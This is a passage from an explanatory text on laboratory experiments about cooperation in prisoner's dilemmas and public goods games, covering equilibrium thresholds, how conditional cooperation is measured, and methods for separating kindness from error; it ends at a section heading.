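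People tend to cooperate less as they play more one-shot games with new partners and see the results. In *On the Determinants of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games*, Dal Bó and Fréchette (2016) pooled data from 15 papers, covering 157,170 choices by 2,415 people. Six of their 32 treatments were one-shot games, with K between 0.2 and 0.69. By the seventh game, cooperation in these six treatments ranged from 5% to 42%.

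### Games with an uncertain end

Most of Dal Bó and Fréchette's data come from games in which each round has a fixed probability p of being followed by another. The expected number of rounds is 1/(1 − p), so a pair with p = 0.75 plays four rounds on average.

Suppose a player's partner uses a strategy known as Grim, which is to cooperate until the other player defects and then defect for the rest of the game. A player who always cooperates with this partner earns R in every round, for an expected total of R/(1 − p). A player who defects from the start earns T once and P in every later round, for an expected total of T + pP/(1 − p). Cooperating pays at least as well if

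p ≥ (T − R)/(T − P).

The threshold of 1/4 in the earlier two-player public goods game is one case of this formula. With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, the threshold is 2/4, or 0.5. Grim is the harshest available punishment, so if it can't keep a selfish player cooperating, no other strategy can. Above the threshold, two players who both use Grim are in equilibrium, but so are two players who always defect, and the theory does not determine which outcome to expect.

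The sucker's payoff S does not appear in this threshold, because a player who is certain that the partner will cooperate never receives it. Real players aren't certain. One simple way to allow for this is to suppose that the partner is equally likely to use Grim or to defect always. When p is 0.6, the game lasts 2.5 rounds on average, and a player can expect to earn:

| | Partner uses Grim | Partner always defects | Average |
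|---|---|---|---|
| **Player uses Grim** | 7.5 | 1.5 | 4.5 |
| **Player always defects** | 6.5 | 2.5 | 4.5 |

The averages are equal, so 0.6 is the point at which cooperating becomes the better bet. For payoffs in general, Grim does at least as well against this mixed partner when

R/(1 − p) + S + pP/(1 − p) ≥ T + pP/(1 − p) + P/(1 − p).

Cancelling the shared term and multiplying by 1 − p gives R − P ≥ (1 − p)(T − S), and therefore

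p ≥ 1 − (R − P)/(T − S).

The fraction is K, so the threshold is 1 − K. When the chance of another round is above this threshold, economists call cooperation "risk dominant". Researchers can therefore use K, an index for comparing one-shot games, to calculate how likely another round must be for cooperation to be a good bet in a repeated game.

Dal Bó and Fréchette checked how well both thresholds predict what people do in the first round. Participants played many repeated games, usually with a different partner in each:

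| | Cannot be an equilibrium | Can be an equilibrium | Not risk dominant | Risk dominant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **First game** | 34% | 51% | 36% | 54% |
| **Seventh game** | 14% | 49% | 16% | 56% |
| **Fifteenth game** | 17% | 53% | 20% | 63% |

Cooperation is more common above either threshold, especially among experienced players. When cooperation can be an equilibrium but is not risk dominant, people cooperate about as rarely as in one-shot games. Passing both thresholds doesn't guarantee much cooperation either. Two treatments with p = 0.875 passed both, but at the start of the seventh game, 86% of people cooperated in one and only about a third in the other.

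A finer measure, the lowest probability of facing a Grim player at which using Grim is worthwhile, does somewhat better. With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, that probability is 1 when p is 0.5, 0.5 when p is 0.6, and 0.2 when p is 0.75. Dal Bó and Fréchette found high cooperation only where this probability was low, so that cooperating was worthwhile even for a player with serious doubts about the partner.

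The table also helps explain why early experiments found that p had such a small effect. Roth and Murnighan (1978) had people play one repeated game per treatment. When they raised p from 0.105 to 0.895, cooperation rose from 19% to 36%. For the same payoffs, Dal Bó and Fréchette's estimates imply a rise from 49% to 62% in people's first game, but from 20% to 81% in their fifteenth.

These patterns suggest that people cooperate for strategic reasons, but kind people might also respond to p. In *Facing the Grim Truth*, Duffy, Hopkins and Kornienko (2026) had participants play against a computer that they knew used Grim, so they had nobody to be kind to and no doubt about the other player's strategy. The payoffs put the threshold at 0.5. First-round cooperation among 100 students rose from about 10% when p was 0.1 to 76% when p was 0.7, which is hard to explain except as an attempt to earn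 more.

Only two students made the best choice every time. More than half cooperated when p was 0.4, where defecting pays more. About half cooperated at least once after defecting in the same game, although the computer was by then certain to defect until the end. The cooperation rate in a game with an uncertain end can therefore reflect both calculation and error, even if the players have no concern for others.

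### Games with a known end

Backward induction implies that selfish players who know which round is last should defect in every round. In experiments, however, people often cooperate in the early rounds.

*Rational Cooperation in the Finitely-Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma* (Kreps, Milgrom and colleagues, 1982) showed that a little doubt about whether the other player is selfish is enough to explain cooperation in a game with a fixed number of rounds. Suppose Ann is selfish, but Bob thinks there is a 10% chance that she can only play Tit-for-Tat, which means cooperating first and then copying Bob's previous move. If Ann defects after Bob has cooperated, Bob knows that she is selfish, and both defect until the end. If she cooperates, Bob still has a reason to cooperate in the hope that she will copy him. Ann therefore cooperates to protect her reputation until the end is near.

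Kreps and colleagues put a limit on how far from the end of the game cooperation can stop. With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0 and a 10% chance, Ann answers cooperation with cooperation under their formula as long as more than 62 rounds remain. This limit does not depend on the length of the game, so in a game of 1,000 rounds she would do this for more than 900. Most laboratory games are much shorter than 62 rounds, but the limit is loose, and cooperation can last much closer to the end.

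Ann will still try to fool Bob even if he knows she is selfish, as long as she isn't sure that he knows. He will pretend to be fooled because he also earns more that way. In another version of the model, each player thinks the other might enjoy mutual cooperation. Long cooperation and constant defection are then both possible equilibria. In all these versions, two entirely selfish people can produce a high cooperation rate.

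Embrey, Fréchette and Yuksel (2017), in *Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, studied how cooperation changes as people gain experience. They reanalysed five earlier experiments and ran a new one in which people played four or eight rounds with one partner, then started again with another, up to 30 times. Mutual cooperation always paid 51 and mutual defection 39. When only one player defected, the defector got 63 and the cooperator 22 in the "easy" game, compared with 87 and 5 in the "difficult" game.

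| | First round, games 1–15 | First round, games 16–30 | Last round, games 1–15 | Last round, games 16–30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Difficult, 4 rounds** | 29% | 20% | 4% | 3% |
| **Difficult, 8 rounds** | 49% | 57% | 8% | 4% |
| **Easy, 4 rounds** | 49% | 45% | 10% | 4% |
| **Easy, 8 rounds** | 80% | 88% | 9% | 3% |

In the easy eight-round game, experienced players cooperated 88% of the time in the first round and 3% of the time in the last. If they had been cooperating out of unconditional kindness, the rate would not have fallen almost to zero. The last-round figure probably understates people's goodwill, because many of them had just seen their partner defect. But Embrey and colleagues cite two experiments designed to separate goodwill from strategic motives, and both found that strategic motives drove most of the cooperation.

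The first-round rates also show that a game's length affects cooperation mainly by changing the value of cooperating. The difficult eight-round game and the easy four-round game are equally risky in the sense that, in both, using Grim earns more than always defecting if the partner has at least a 41% chance of using Grim. First-round cooperation did not differ significantly between them, although backward induction takes twice as many steps in the longer game.

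With practice, most people settled on cooperating up to a certain round and defecting from then on. Someone who expects a partner to start defecting in round 7 does best to start in round 6, and the partner can reason the same way. In the easy eight-round game, the round in which cooperation most often broke down moved about one round earlier for every ten games played. But people were also learning not to defect at the start, which pushed the overall rate up. Cooperation over all eight rounds was 48% in the first game, 61% in the eighth and 52% in the thirtieth. An experiment that stopped after eight games would therefore have shown cooperation rising with experience, even though it fell in later games.

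Knowing when a game will end seems to change how people play from the beginning. In *Cooperation under the Shadow of the Future*, Dal Bó compared games of the same expected length and found more cooperation when the end was uncertain. A similar comparison of public goods games found no difference in average contributions, though contributions fell more between the first and last rounds when people knew which round was last. In *Beliefs in Repeated Games*, Aoyagi, Fréchette and Yuksel asked players what they expected their partners to do. Players' answers were generally accurate, and players expected behaviour to develop differently when the end was known than when it was uncertain.

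### Three rates of 49%

In the one-shot game with the highest K, 49% of Gächter and colleagues' students cooperated. The rate was also 49% in the first round of people's seventh uncertain-end game, averaged over the treatments where cooperation could be an equilibrium. It was 49% again in the first round of the easy four-round games, across each person's first 15 games.

The students had nothing to gain from cooperating, so their 49% cooperation rate reflects a mixture of goodwill, expectations about the other person and error. The uncertain-end average combines treatments in which nobody cooperated with others in which 87% did, and much of that spread comes from differences in how risky it was to try for the cooperative equilibrium. In the four-round games, cooperation dropped to 10% by the last round, so much of the 49% first-round cooperation was probably an attempt to keep a partner cooperating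 for a while.

To interpret a cooperation rate, a reader needs to know the four payoffs, the number of rounds, whether the players knew that number, whether they kept the same partner, and how many games they had already played. The same is true of rates for language models and learning algorithms.

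## How conditional cooperation is measured

In one-shot prisoner's dilemmas, people who expect their partner to cooperate are much more likely to cooperate themselves. This doesn't prove that the expectation causes the cooperation, because people who plan to cooperate may assume that others are like them. To find out how someone responds to others, a researcher needs to know what that person would do if the others gave a little and if they gave a lot. In the 1960s, Reinhard Selten proposed what is now called the strategy method, in which players state in advance what they would do in each situation that could arise. Fischbacher, Gächter and Fehr (2001), in *Are people conditionally cooperative?*, adapted it to the public goods game, and their version has become the standard measure of conditional cooperation.

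### The table of 21 choices

Fischbacher and colleagues recruited 44 students in Zurich, none of whom studied economics. The students played once, in groups of four, with 20 tokens each and m = 0.4. All of them first correctly answered ten questions about how the payoffs worked.

Each student first chose an unconditional contribution, a single number of tokens, as in an ordinary one-shot game. Then they filled in a table with 21 entries, writing how much they would contribute if the other three contributed an average of 0 tokens, 1 token, and so on up to 20, with averages rounded to whole numbers.

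Either decision could determine what a student earned. Once everyone had finished, one participant threw a four-sided die to pick one member of each group. That member contributed the amount in their table, and the other three contributed their unconditional amounts. Suppose the die picks a student whose unconditional contribution was 10, and the other three chose 4, 6 and 8. Those three gave 6 on average, so the experimenters look up 6 in the student's table. If the entry is 5, the group contributes 23 tokens, and the student earns 20 − 5 + 0.4 × 23 = 24.2.

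The member picked by the die in effect moves last, knowing the others' average contribution. Nobody can react to the last move, so a selfish student who understands the game should enter 21 zeros. The unconditional contribution is a little harder to interpret, because a selfish student might hope that it will draw a larger contribution from the last mover. With these payoffs, that rarely makes sense. One extra token raises the average by a third of a token, so a last mover who matches the average adds about a third of a token. This is worth 0.13 to the first student, who gave up 0.6 by contributing the extra token.

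Here are some simplified examples of how people might fill in the table, showing five of the 21 entries:

| Others' average contribution | 0 | 5 | 10 | 15 | 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Free-rider** | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **Exact matcher** | 0 | 5 | 10 | 15 | 20 |
| **Partial matcher** | 0 | 3 | 6 | 9 | 12 |
| **Hump-shaped contributor** | 0 | 5 | 10 | 5 | 0 |

### How many people match

Of the 44 students, 22 (50%) were conditional cooperators, meaning that they contributed more when the others did. Another 13 (30%) entered only zeros, and 6 (14%) contributed more as the others' average rose to a certain point, then less as it rose further. The other three fitted none of these patterns. Only four students matched the others' average exactly. When conditional cooperators didn't match it, they usually gave less, and only 12% of their entries were above it.

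The 13 free-riders had contributed 2 tokens on average in the unconditional decision, which is surprising because they then entered 21 zeros in the table. They may have realized only while filling in the table that keeping everything always earns more. *The sophistication of conditional cooperators* (Fallucchi, Luccasen and Turocy, 2022) found some support for this. In three earlier experiments with the usual design, 14 of 65 free-riders made a positive unconditional contribution. In the paper's own experiment, where the screen showed what each token would earn in either account, only 2 of 33 did.

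Fischbacher and Gächter (2009), in *Social Preferences, Beliefs and the Dynamics of Free Riding*, repeated the measurement with 140 students and found 55% conditional cooperators, 23% free-riders and 12% hump-shaped contributors. Other researchers ran it too, but they didn't all sort people into types in the same way. Thöni and Volk (2018), in *Conditional cooperation*, therefore gathered data from 17 replications, with more than 7,000 participants, and applied a single rule to all of them. The pooled shares were:

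| | Original 44 students | Pooled replications |
|---|---|---|
| **Conditional cooperators** | 50% | 61% |
| **Free-riders** | 30% | 19% |
| **Hump-shaped contributors** | 14% | 10% |
| **Same positive amount throughout** | 2% | 4% |

*Are Poor People Conditionally Cooperative* (Allen, Karachiwalla and Rakshit, 2025) spells out Thöni and Volk's rule, which classifies a person as a conditional cooperator if the correlation between their entries and the others' average is at least 0.5, or if their entries never fall as the average rises and the last is higher than the first. Someone who gives 1 token when the others give all 20, and nothing otherwise, therefore counts as a conditional cooperator. The usual version of the original rule, which requires a statistically significant rank correlation, would leave that person unclassified.

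Some tables fit two types. Suppose someone matches the others up to 12 tokens and then gives one token less for each further token the others give, ending at 4. The correlation is just above 0.5, but the table also has a hump. Thöni and Volk settle such cases by comparing the last entry with the person's average entry. Here the last entry is lower (4 against 6.6), so the person is classified as a hump-shaped contributor.

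Thöni and Volk conclude that the original findings mostly hold up under their rule. The differences between the two columns above also reflect different participants, so they don't show how much the rule matters. Applying two rules to the same people helps show this. Fallucchi and colleagues assign each person to the closest of five simple patterns: giving nothing, half the others' average, the full average, 10 tokens or 20 tokens. When they sorted the original 44 students this way, 43% were closest to giving nothing, compared with 30% classified as free-riders under the first rule. About 20% were closest to giving half the average and 27% to matching it.

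Schäffer, Král and Kun (2025), in *New Categories of Conditional Contribution Strategies in the Public Goods Game*, object to the label "conditional cooperator". Someone who always gives a tenth of what the others give has a correlation close to 1 but never gives more than 2 of 20 tokens. In an online survey of 265 people in Hungary, 80% were conditional cooperators under the original rule. Only 43% matched the average exactly, and about 14% gave no more than the others and often less. Schäffer and colleagues would rather call this last group "conditional free riders". The survey paid nothing for any answer, so people could claim to match without giving up any money, and the share of exact matchers may be too high.

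Most of the replications used students in rich countries, but Allen and colleagues tried a version of the method with 1,248 households in rural Mozambique. They gave each household 100 meticais (about $1.55) and asked how much it would donate to a new school meals programme if none of seven other local households donated, if one did, and so on up to all seven. Under Thöni and Volk's rule, only 16% were conditional cooperators, and 57% fitted no type. The most common pattern, at 30%, was to give less as more households gave.

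When they didn't know what the others would do, 96% of the households donated something, so this result doesn't show that poor people are less cooperative. The programme differed from a linear public goods game, where each token contributed is worth as much as the last. If a school needs a certain amount of soap, a donation may be less useful once the neighbours have paid for most of it. The interviewers also asked about the number of donors instead of the average donation, so the two sets of results aren't directly comparable.

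### Whether people keep the same type

Papers often describe free-riders and conditional cooperators as kinds of people. That makes sense only if someone's type in one experiment helps predict how they will behave in another. Fischbacher and colleagues had students fill in a second, hypothetical table after the experiment, and their answers hardly changed, but they filled in both tables in the same session. The evidence over longer periods is mixed. Schäffer and colleagues cite two studies that found stable types and one that suggests types are not stable.

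Eichenseer and Moser (2019), in *Conditional cooperation*, compared players' cooperation types across two games. They had 232 American online workers fill in the public goods table and play a sequential prisoner's dilemma, in which one player moves first and the other responds. Each player got 20 points if both cooperated and 10 if both defected. If only one defected, the defector got 30 and the cooperator got nothing. As second movers, 58% chose to cooperate only if the first mover did, and 34% always defected.

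Of the people who were conditional cooperators in the prisoner's dilemma, 93% were also conditional cooperators in the public goods game, compared with 60% of everyone else, so the 93% figure alone overstates how stable behavior was across the two games. Of those who always defected in the prisoner's dilemma, only 35% were free-riders in the public goods game, while 56% were conditional cooperators. Free-riding in the public goods game was a better predictor, since 84% of free-riders always defected in the prisoner's dilemma.

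Eichenseer and Moser suggest that the public goods game is harder to understand, and that some selfish people look cooperative in it because they are confused. Another possible explanation is that the prisoner's dilemma doesn't allow partial cooperation. Someone willing to give half of what the others give has to choose between full cooperation and none, and may choose none. The results also fit this explanation, since about 80% of people who strongly matched others' contributions in the public goods game were conditional cooperators in the prisoner's dilemma, compared with 50% of those who matched them weakly.

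People also change type within the same game when the payoffs change. In *Social Preferences and the Variability of Conditional Cooperation* (Baader, Gächter and colleagues, 2024), people played eight sequential prisoner's dilemmas. Most second movers returned cooperation in some games and free-rode in others, and few were conditional cooperators in all eight. Second movers were more likely to return cooperation when defecting would gain them less, and when it would cost the first mover more.

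In a second study with 64 games, Baader and colleagues estimated how much weight each person put on the other player's earnings, allowing for some randomness in their choices. The weight was positive for most people. Baader and colleagues conclude that conditional cooperation is "not a fixed trait" but results from both people's concern for others and the incentives they face. A person's type could therefore change from one game to the next even if their concern for others stayed the same.

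### Why someone might match

Simple altruism doesn't explain why people match others' contributions in the linear game, because it gives them the same reason to contribute however much the others contribute. As *What Drives Conditional Cooperation in Public Good Games* points out, the same is true of "warm glow", the pleasure people get from the act of giving.

Several better explanations could each produce the same table. People may dislike unequal earnings, or they may want to repay kindness (reciprocity). They may copy others without thinking much about the payoffs (conformity), or feel bound by a social norm that everyone should do their share. Some people even match contributions made by a computer, as a later section discusses.

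Inequality aversion is the easiest to write down. In a model that Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt published in 1999, a player with earnings π has utility

U = π − [α/(n − 1)] × (total amount by which others are ahead) − [β/(n − 1)] × (total amount by which others are behind).

Here α measures how much the player dislikes earning less than others, and β how much they dislike earning more. The player's earnings are compared with those of each of the n − 1 other players separately, so a player who is ahead of one person and behind another dislikes both differences.

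Suppose that the other three players each contribute G tokens and the player contributes g, which is no more than G. Everyone receives the same amount from the shared account, so the player is ahead of each of the others by G − g, the difference in what they kept. The player's utility is

U = 20 − g + m(3G + g) − β(G − g).

Contributing one more token changes this by −1 + m + β. If β is greater than 1 − m, the player gains from each additional token up to G. Each token above G costs the player 1 − m and also puts the player behind, so the player stops at G. If β is less than 1 − m, the player contributes nothing. With m = 0.4, matching requires a β of at least 0.6.

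If the others each contribute 10, for example, a free-rider earns 32 and the others earn 22 each. If the player matches them instead, everyone earns 26. The player therefore gives up 6 tokens to eliminate a 10-token lead. A player with β = 0.7 values free-riding at 32 − 7 = 25 and prefers to match, while one with β = 0.5 values it at 32 − 5 = 27 and prefers to free-ride.

A β of 0.6 is a strong dislike of being ahead. When a player divides $10 with a stranger, each dollar given away costs the player $1 and narrows the gap by $2, so a β of 0.5 is enough to make the player split the money equally.

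In this model, a player's type can change without any change in their preferences. A player with β = 0.5 free-rides when m = 0.4 but matches others' contributions when m = 0.75, because the higher m lowers the threshold for β to 0.25.

The 21-entry table has one entry for each average contribution, so it leaves out how a player's answer depends on what each of the others gave. An average of 10 could mean that all three of the others gave 10, or that they gave 0, 10 and 20. A player with β = 0.8 would give 10 in the first case and nothing in the second. In the second case, each token given narrows the player's lead over two people, which is worth 2 × 0.8/3 = 0.53, but it costs 0.6 and leaves the player further behind the one who gave nothing.

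The model doesn't explain partial matching well. Under the model, when the others all give the same amount, a player should match them fully or give nothing, but most of the conditional cooperators in Zurich gave an amount in between. They may have been imagining unequal contributions or had a different motive.

### When matching would waste money

Fallucchi and colleagues looked for a situation in which people who match others' contributions out of confusion would behave differently from people who match them after thinking it through. They had 148 people at the University of East Anglia fill in the table for four games. One was the standard game with m = 0.4. In the other three, each token contributed still paid 40p to every member, but some tokens were worth less than 40p to the person who kept them.

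In the simplest of these games, each player had 20 tokens, worth between 1p and £1.15 each if kept. Seven were worth less than 40p, so a selfish player would contribute those seven and keep the rest. Anyone who contributed fewer than seven would earn less and leave the rest of the group worse off too. The screen showed the value of every token and put the least valuable ones into the shared account first.

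Someone who simply copies the others would give 3 tokens when they give 3, which wastes money. Someone who wants to do their share and understands the game would give 7 in that case, and start matching only when the others give more than 7:

| Others' average contribution | 0 | 3 | 7 | 12 | 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Selfish player** | 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| **Player who always copies** | 0 | 3 | 7 | 12 | 20 |
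| **Player who matches only when it helps** | 7 | 7 | 7 | 12 | 20 |

About 27% of the participants were strong matchers in the standard game. In this new game, their most typical table was almost identical to the one in the last row. They also switched between self-interest and matching in the two remaining games, where the selfish contribution, the one that earned a player the most, depended on what the others gave. In one game, the selfish contribution fell from 9 to 2 as the others gave more. The strong matchers' typical contribution fell with it at first, then rose once matching the others helped the group.

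People who didn't understand the payoffs seem unlikely to have done this. Only 4 of the 148 participants regularly made wasteful choices in all three new games, and 2 of them were strong matchers. The roughly 15% of participants whose tables were closest to a constant 10 tokens showed more signs of confusion. They averaged 201 seconds on the questions about the rules, compared with about 115 for strong matchers, and tended to give around 10 tokens in all four games. If this is how confused people behave, they split their tokens evenly more often than they match.

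These results don't show that everyone the original rule classifies as a conditional cooperator really is one. Weak matchers, another 22% of participants, mostly stayed close to the selfish contribution in the new games. The helpful screen may also have prevented some confusion that would have occurred with the usual table.

Fallucchi and colleagues think the strong matchers were following a norm of giving at least as much as others do. In the model they use, a player who gives g when the others average G suffers a psychological loss of ρ(G − g)² for giving less than the average, and no loss for giving more. In the standard game, this player gives about 0.3/ρ tokens less than the average, so someone with ρ = 0.1 gives 3 tokens less. Unlike the inequality model, this one allows partial matching. If ρ is above about 0.6, the player matches the average exactly.

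They reject the other explanations because none fits the point at which matching began. Conformity alone would have led people to copy low contributions too. Warm glow would have had to start just as the others' average passed the selfish contribution, which would be an unlikely coincidence.

Inequality aversion has a similar problem. In the simplest new game, a player needs a β (dislike of being ahead) of about 0.65 to match the others all the way up to 20 tokens. Fehr and Schmidt assumed that people dislike being behind at least as much, so this player's α (dislike of being behind) would also be at least 0.65. When the others gave nothing, such a player would give at most 4 tokens, because giving more would leave them too far behind, but the typical strong matcher gave 7.

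But this argument depends on Fehr and Schmidt's assumption. A player who dislikes being ahead and doesn't mind being behind would give 7 when the others gave nothing, and match them once they gave more than 7. In this game, that player would make the same choices as someone following the norm.

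## Separating preference from error by changing the payoffs

Mistakes are hard to see in the standard public goods game because a selfish player can only err by giving too much, and even random choices look like a normal first round. Several researchers have therefore changed the payoffs so that kindness and error lead to different choices. Fallucchi and colleagues designed games in which contributing too little could waste money for the whole group, which made some mistakes easy to spot.

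### Mistakes that depend on what they cost

Few people choose completely at random, and a mistake that costs a dollar is probably rarer than one that costs a cent. Economists often describe this with the logit model, in which the probability of choosing an option x is proportional to exp(U(x)/μ). U(x) is what the player gets from the option, and μ measures the noise in the player's choices. A player with a μ close to zero almost always picks the best option, while one with a very large μ picks almost at random. When there are two options, the probability of picking the worse one is

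1/(1 + exp(loss/μ)).

Suppose a selfish player has to contribute either all 20 tokens or none, with m = 0.4. Contributing costs 12 tokens. If μ is also 12, the player contributes with probability 1/(1 + e), or about 27% of the time. If m rises to 0.8, the cost falls to 4 tokens and the player contributes 42% of the time. People in repeated games usually give more when m is higher, and the example shows they could do this without caring about the group.

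If m were 1.6, the player would gain 12 tokens by contributing. With the same amount of noise, the player would contribute 73% of the time and mistakenly keep the tokens the other 27%, which would now look like selfishness.

Different causes of giving therefore predict different responses to the payoffs:

| | Giver's cost falls | Others' benefit rises | Contributing pays the giver |
|---|---|---|---|
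| **Selfish, but makes mistakes** | Gives more | No change | Gives too little |
| **Cares about others' earnings** | Gives more | Gives more | Gives everything |
| **Enjoys the act of giving (warm glow)** | Gives more | No change | Gives everything |
| **Wants to earn more than others** | Gives more | Gives less | May give too little |

Giving more when others would benefit more is evidence of concern for others. If people hold back even when contributing would earn them more, the reason can't be concern for others or warm glow, which leaves error and rivalry as possible explanations.

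### Paying people by rank

Andreoni tested for confusion by removing the reason to be kind. In the experiment, 120 economics students played ten rounds in groups of five that changed every round, with 60 tokens each and m = 0.5. Forty students played the ordinary game. Another 40 received cash according to how their game earnings ranked within their group: 95 cents for first place, then 87, 80, 73 and 65. Students who tied each received the average of the payments for their places.

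Contributing nothing was still the selfish choice, because whoever contributed least ranked highest. But the five members always received $4 in total, so nobody could make the group richer. If all five kept their tokens, they tied and got 80 cents each. If three contributed everything, they each earned 90 cents in the game instead of 60, but the two free-riders each earned 150. The contributors then shared the bottom three places and took home about 73 cents each, while the free-riders took home 91.

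Someone who contributes under these rules has probably misunderstood them. Seeing a rank might change how people play even if it doesn't affect their pay, so Andreoni showed a third group of 40 their ranks but paid them their ordinary earnings.

| | Contributed, round 1 | Contributed, round 10 | Contributed, all rounds | People giving something, all rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Ordinary game** | 56.0% | 26.5% | 44.1% | 72.3% |
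| **Ranks shown, ordinary pay** | 45.8% | 9.0% | 22.8% | 56.8% |
| **Paid by rank** | 32.7% | 5.4% | 12.6% | 25.5% |

Andreoni classified the giving in the bottom row as confusion. The difference between the bottom two rows measures kindness, and the difference between the top two could reflect either. Averaged over the ten rounds, 33% of cooperative choices were due to confusion, 43% to kindness and 23% to one or the other. Kindness therefore accounts for between 43% and 67%, which Andreoni summarises as about half. Confusion's share fell from 81% in the first round to 14% in the last.

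These percentages count people who gave anything. If we count tokens instead, the range is much wider, and kindness could account for 23% to 72% of the tokens contributed. The range is wide because merely showing people their ranks cut contributions by 21 percentage points, about half of the total, and this drop could reflect less kindness or less confusion.

The method assumes that paying by rank removes kindness and leaves confusion unchanged, but neither is certain. One student who was paid by rank began giving everything away halfway through, to "give others a chance", and Andreoni's method counted this as confusion. The ranking rule also makes the game more complicated, which may have confused people further. As Andreoni points out, both problems would make kindness look less common than it is.

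Andreoni's method could also be biased in the other direction. Some students may not have noticed in the ordinary game that keeping tokens pays more, but realised it once they were competing for first place. The method would then count their earlier mistaken contributions as kindness. The third group doesn't rule this out, because those students saw their ranks but weren't paid according to them. Still, Houser and Kurzban's *Revisiting Kindness and Confusion in Public Goods Experiments* (2002), which used computer partners instead of ranks, also attributed about half of cooperation to confusion.

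### Changing the value of a token

Thomas Palfrey and Jeffrey Prisbrey took a different approach in *Anomalous Behavior in Linear Public Goods Experiments* (1993). In groups of four at Caltech, each token contributed earned every member a fixed number of points, V. A token kept was worth between 1 and 20 points to its owner, and this private value changed at random every round. If V is 6, someone whose tokens are worth 4 points gains 2 by contributing one, while someone whose tokens are worth 10 loses 4.

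A selfish player contributes tokens worth less than V and keeps those worth more. A player who gets a warm glow worth 3 points from each contribution gives up tokens worth as much as 9 when V is 6. A player who makes mistakes sometimes keeps tokens they would normally contribute, or contributes tokens they would normally keep. Researchers can estimate where a person switches and how often they make mistakes by observing that person's decisions at many different token values.

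The single rule that best fitted the Caltech data was to contribute tokens worth up to 1.1 times V, which is close to the selfish rule. It misclassified 12.5% of decisions. A probit model, which treats the mistakes as normally distributed, gave a higher switching point of 1.64 times V for inexperienced players and 1.40 times V for experienced ones. The estimated generosity therefore depends a good deal on how the researcher models error.

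Varying V can distinguish warm glow from altruism. With V = 6 and a token worth 10, a contributor loses 4 points and the other three members gain a total of 18. With V = 10 and a token worth 14, the contributor still loses 4, but the others gain 30. An altruist would be more willing to contribute in the second case, while someone who just enjoys giving would be equally willing in both. In *Anomalous Behavior in Public Goods Experiments*, Palfrey and Prisbrey (1997) found a warm glow that varied between people and was small on average. They rejected an altruism effect.

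They had also run a similar experiment with 48 first-year economics students in Barcelona (*Altruism, reputation and noise in linear public goods experiments*, Palfrey and Prisbrey, 1996). The best-fitting switching point for the whole group was exactly the selfish one, as were about 30% of the individual estimates. The rest were spread fairly evenly on both sides. Some students contributed tokens worth more than V, and about as many kept tokens that would have earned them more in the shared account.

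Palfrey and Prisbrey then looked only at the decisions in which contributing cost the player money, the only kind in the standard game. There, the students contributed about as much as people in other experiments had. Mistakes and individual differences that balanced out in the full data all looked like generosity in this subset.

But people free-ride much more in these games than in the standard one, so the estimates are hard to apply elsewhere. The Caltech players made the selfish choice in every round of a ten-round game about 46% of the time, compared with 9% in similar games that Isaac and Walker had run with fixed values. When Palfrey and Prisbrey gave everyone the same fixed value, the usual high contributions returned, so neither their participants nor their procedures explain the difference. Showing players one another's token values didn't bring the high contributions back.

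Palfrey and Prisbrey had no full explanation. Perhaps a value that changes every round draws attention to the comparison between keeping and contributing. If so, the design removes some of the confusion it is supposed to measure.

Brandts and Schram (2001), in *Cooperation and Noise in Public Goods Experiments*, found a smaller role for error. They had people state in every round how much they would contribute at several rates of return. They identified two main types of player and concluded that errors alone could not explain what people did.

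### Separating the giver's cost from everyone else's benefit

Raising m in the standard game makes contributing both cheaper and more useful to others. Goeree, Holt and Laury (2002), in *Private costs and public benefits*, varied these two effects separately. They gave 32 students a sheet with ten decisions, each about how to divide 25 tokens. A token was always worth 5 cents if kept. If contributed, it returned 2 or 4 cents to the contributor and between 2 and 12 cents to each other member of the group. The students received no feedback, and a die roll determined which decision counted for payment.

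The table shows the average number of tokens contributed:

| Players | Cost to giver per token | Others get 2¢ each | Others get 4¢ each | Others get 6¢ each | Others get 12¢ each |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **2** | 1¢ | 6.7 | 12.4 | 11.7 | 14.5 |
| **4** | 1¢ | 10.7 | 10.6 | 14.3 | – |
| **2** | 3¢ | – | – | 7.7 | – |
| **4** | 3¢ | 4.9 | – | 10.5 | – |

In groups of four with a cost of 3 cents, contributions rose from 4.9 to 10.5 tokens when the benefit to each of the others increased from 2 cents to 6. Selfish players who make mistakes would not respond like this, because their own payoffs are the same in both cases. Contributions also rose from 4.9 to 10.7 tokens when the cost fell from 3 cents to 1 and the others still got 2 cents each, but either kindness or error could explain that increase.

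Goeree and colleagues combined preference and error in one model. A player's utility is their own earnings plus *a* times the total earnings of the others, and the logit formula converts utilities into choice probabilities. The best estimates were *a* = 0.10 and an error parameter μ of 19 cents. An average student would therefore give up at most 10 cents to give someone else a dollar. When Goeree and colleagues added a warm-glow term, it was not significant, whereas Palfrey and Prisbrey had found a significant warm-glow effect.

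These estimates imply that much of the giving was noise. When each token costs 3 cents, a player with no altruism (*a* = 0) and μ = 19 would contribute 5.4 of the 25 tokens on average, by mistake. Setting *a* to 0.10 raises this to 6.4 tokens if the others gain 6 cents in total from each token, and to 9.1 if they gain 18. In this model, altruism accounts for all of the response to other people's benefit but less than half of the contributions at this cost.

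The students also differed widely, with individual estimates of *a* ranging from −0.5 to 0.45, excluding three students who never contributed. They gave more when one person received the whole benefit than when three people shared the same total, which the simple model does not predict. At a cost of 3 cents, for example, they gave 7.7 tokens when one person got 6 cents and 4.9 when three people got 2 cents each. The inequality-aversion model from the previous section also fit these data poorly. The estimate for α, the dislike of earning less than others, was −0.22, which would imply that people liked it when others earned more than they did.

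Goeree and colleagues' interpretation assumes that the students understood who would receive each return. A student who vaguely thought that a larger number made contributing a better investment would also have given more when the benefit to others rose. To test for this confusion, researchers need games in which nobody else can benefit, which the next section covers.

Seeing all ten decisions together may also have made people more responsive. The students revised 18% of their choices, so many of them were probably comparing decisions. They gave 20% of their tokens in the decision that matches a standard four-player game with m = 0.4, and 42% in the one that matches the same game with m = 0.8. When Struwe and colleagues tested these two values on people who each made a single decision, contributions hardly differed. This suggests that people may care about the benefit to others but respond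 to its size mainly when they have something to compare it with.

### When contributing pays

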